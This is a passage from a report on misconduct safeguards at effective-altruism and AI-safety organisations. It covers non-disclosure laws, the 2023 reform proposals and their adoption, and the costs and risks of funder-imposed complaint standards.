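Since 2022, California has required such clauses in employment and severance agreements to leave people free to discuss unlawful acts at work. A federal law from the same year prevents employers from enforcing agreements to stay silent about sexual harassment if they were made before the dispute arose. Neither law protects someone who describes a leader's bad judgement or strange theories, which may be legal.

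These laws may also have little effect on informal promises, such as the one that people leaving Leverage allegedly made to the organization or the understanding that Woods wanted with Nonlinear's staff. A person may keep such a promise because they do not know it is unenforceable, or because they still need a reference.

Funders could easily help by refusing to fund organisations that use these agreements. Wellcome takes a smaller step by strongly discouraging confidentiality agreements that would stop a grantee from telling Wellcome about a complaint. A complete ban would go too far, because some victims want confidentiality and some accused people will not settle without it. But the two sides can sometimes settle without a confidentiality clause, as CEA and Lorenz did.

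### The reform proposals of 2023

In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, an anonymous group called ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better*, a long essay on the EA Forum. It argued that a small number of donors and leaders had too much influence and that people were afraid to criticise them. Several of its many proposals bear on misconduct and dependence.

| Proposal | Position in late 2026 |
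|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers in EA organisations | Partly adopted. Coefficient Giving takes reports through EthicsPoint, but there is no common scheme |
| Report grantmakers' conflicts of interest in detail | Adopted inside Coefficient Giving, which does not publish them by default |
| Make funding decisions collectively within five years | Not adopted. Two people can approve a typical Coefficient grant |
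| Award some grants by lottery after removing bad applications | No main AI safety funder seems to do this |
| Make organisations less reliant on EA funders | Partly happening as new funders arrive, though Coefficient still expects to supply over half the money in 2026 |

Later in 2023 Julia Wise helped run a small task force on reforms at EA organisations. It gathered suggestions and published advice on subjects such as boards, conflicts of interest and how to raise concerns, but it could not order any organisation to change. The break-up of Effective Ventures also reduced the number of projects under the same two boards.

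It is hard to say how much either effort achieved, because the FTX collapse and the Cotton-Barratt case had given Effective Ventures strong reasons to change anyway. Organisations mostly adopted reforms that let them keep their power. Collective decisions and lotteries would have taken decisions away from donors and their staff. There are also good arguments against both, since a vote can reward popular applicants and a lottery makes less use of expert grantmakers' knowledge.

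### What the safeguards would cost

A system that makes complaints easier will also receive some false or mistaken ones. In the NIH figures, 113 of the 352 allegations of sexual harassment or discrimination led to no formal investigation, and at least 121 investigations had not substantiated the claim. These figures don't measure how many allegations were false or mistaken, because an unsubstantiated claim may be true but impossible to prove. An accused person still needs to know the allegation and be able to answer it and appeal, especially if the penalty could end a career.

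Funders can limit the harm from false accusations by matching their response to the strength of the evidence. An untested complaint might justify asking a grantee to keep the complainant and the accused apart, but removing someone from a grant should normally require a finding of misconduct. Wellcome reserves judgement until an investigation ends, though it may delay a new award in the meantime.

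Small organisations would also have more paperwork. The University of Oxford's *Research funder policies and requirement on bullying and harassment* explains to university staff how reporting rules differ between several funders. Oxford has administrators to follow these rules, but a new AI safety group may have four researchers and no HR staff.

An investigation could cost much more. If an outside lawyer charges $500 an hour and spends 60 hours on a complaint, the bill is $30,000, or 5% of the annual budget of a group that spends $600,000. Few small groups set aside money for this, so a director might be tempted to handle the complaint informally. If 100 groups each paid $3,000 a year into a shared fund, it could cover ten such investigations a year. A large funder could provide the full $300,000 a year, which is less than many single grants, and apply one set of rules to every grantee.

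The most serious drawback of minimum standards may be that they give more power to already powerful funders. If Coefficient Giving decided that a director had handled a complaint badly, the director might have nowhere else to apply for funding. Grantees might also agree to vague rules they consider unfair. Private funders have no equivalent of the inspectors general who audited the NSF and the NIH and published those agencies' failures.

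Standards would be less open to abuse if funders required a fair procedure and left the verdict to someone independent of both the funder and the grantee. Funders could publish the rules, give reasons for any penalty and let grantees appeal to an outsider. Complaints about a funder's own staff would need the same safeguards. EthicsPoint passes reports about Coefficient's staff to Coefficient, which then decides what to do.
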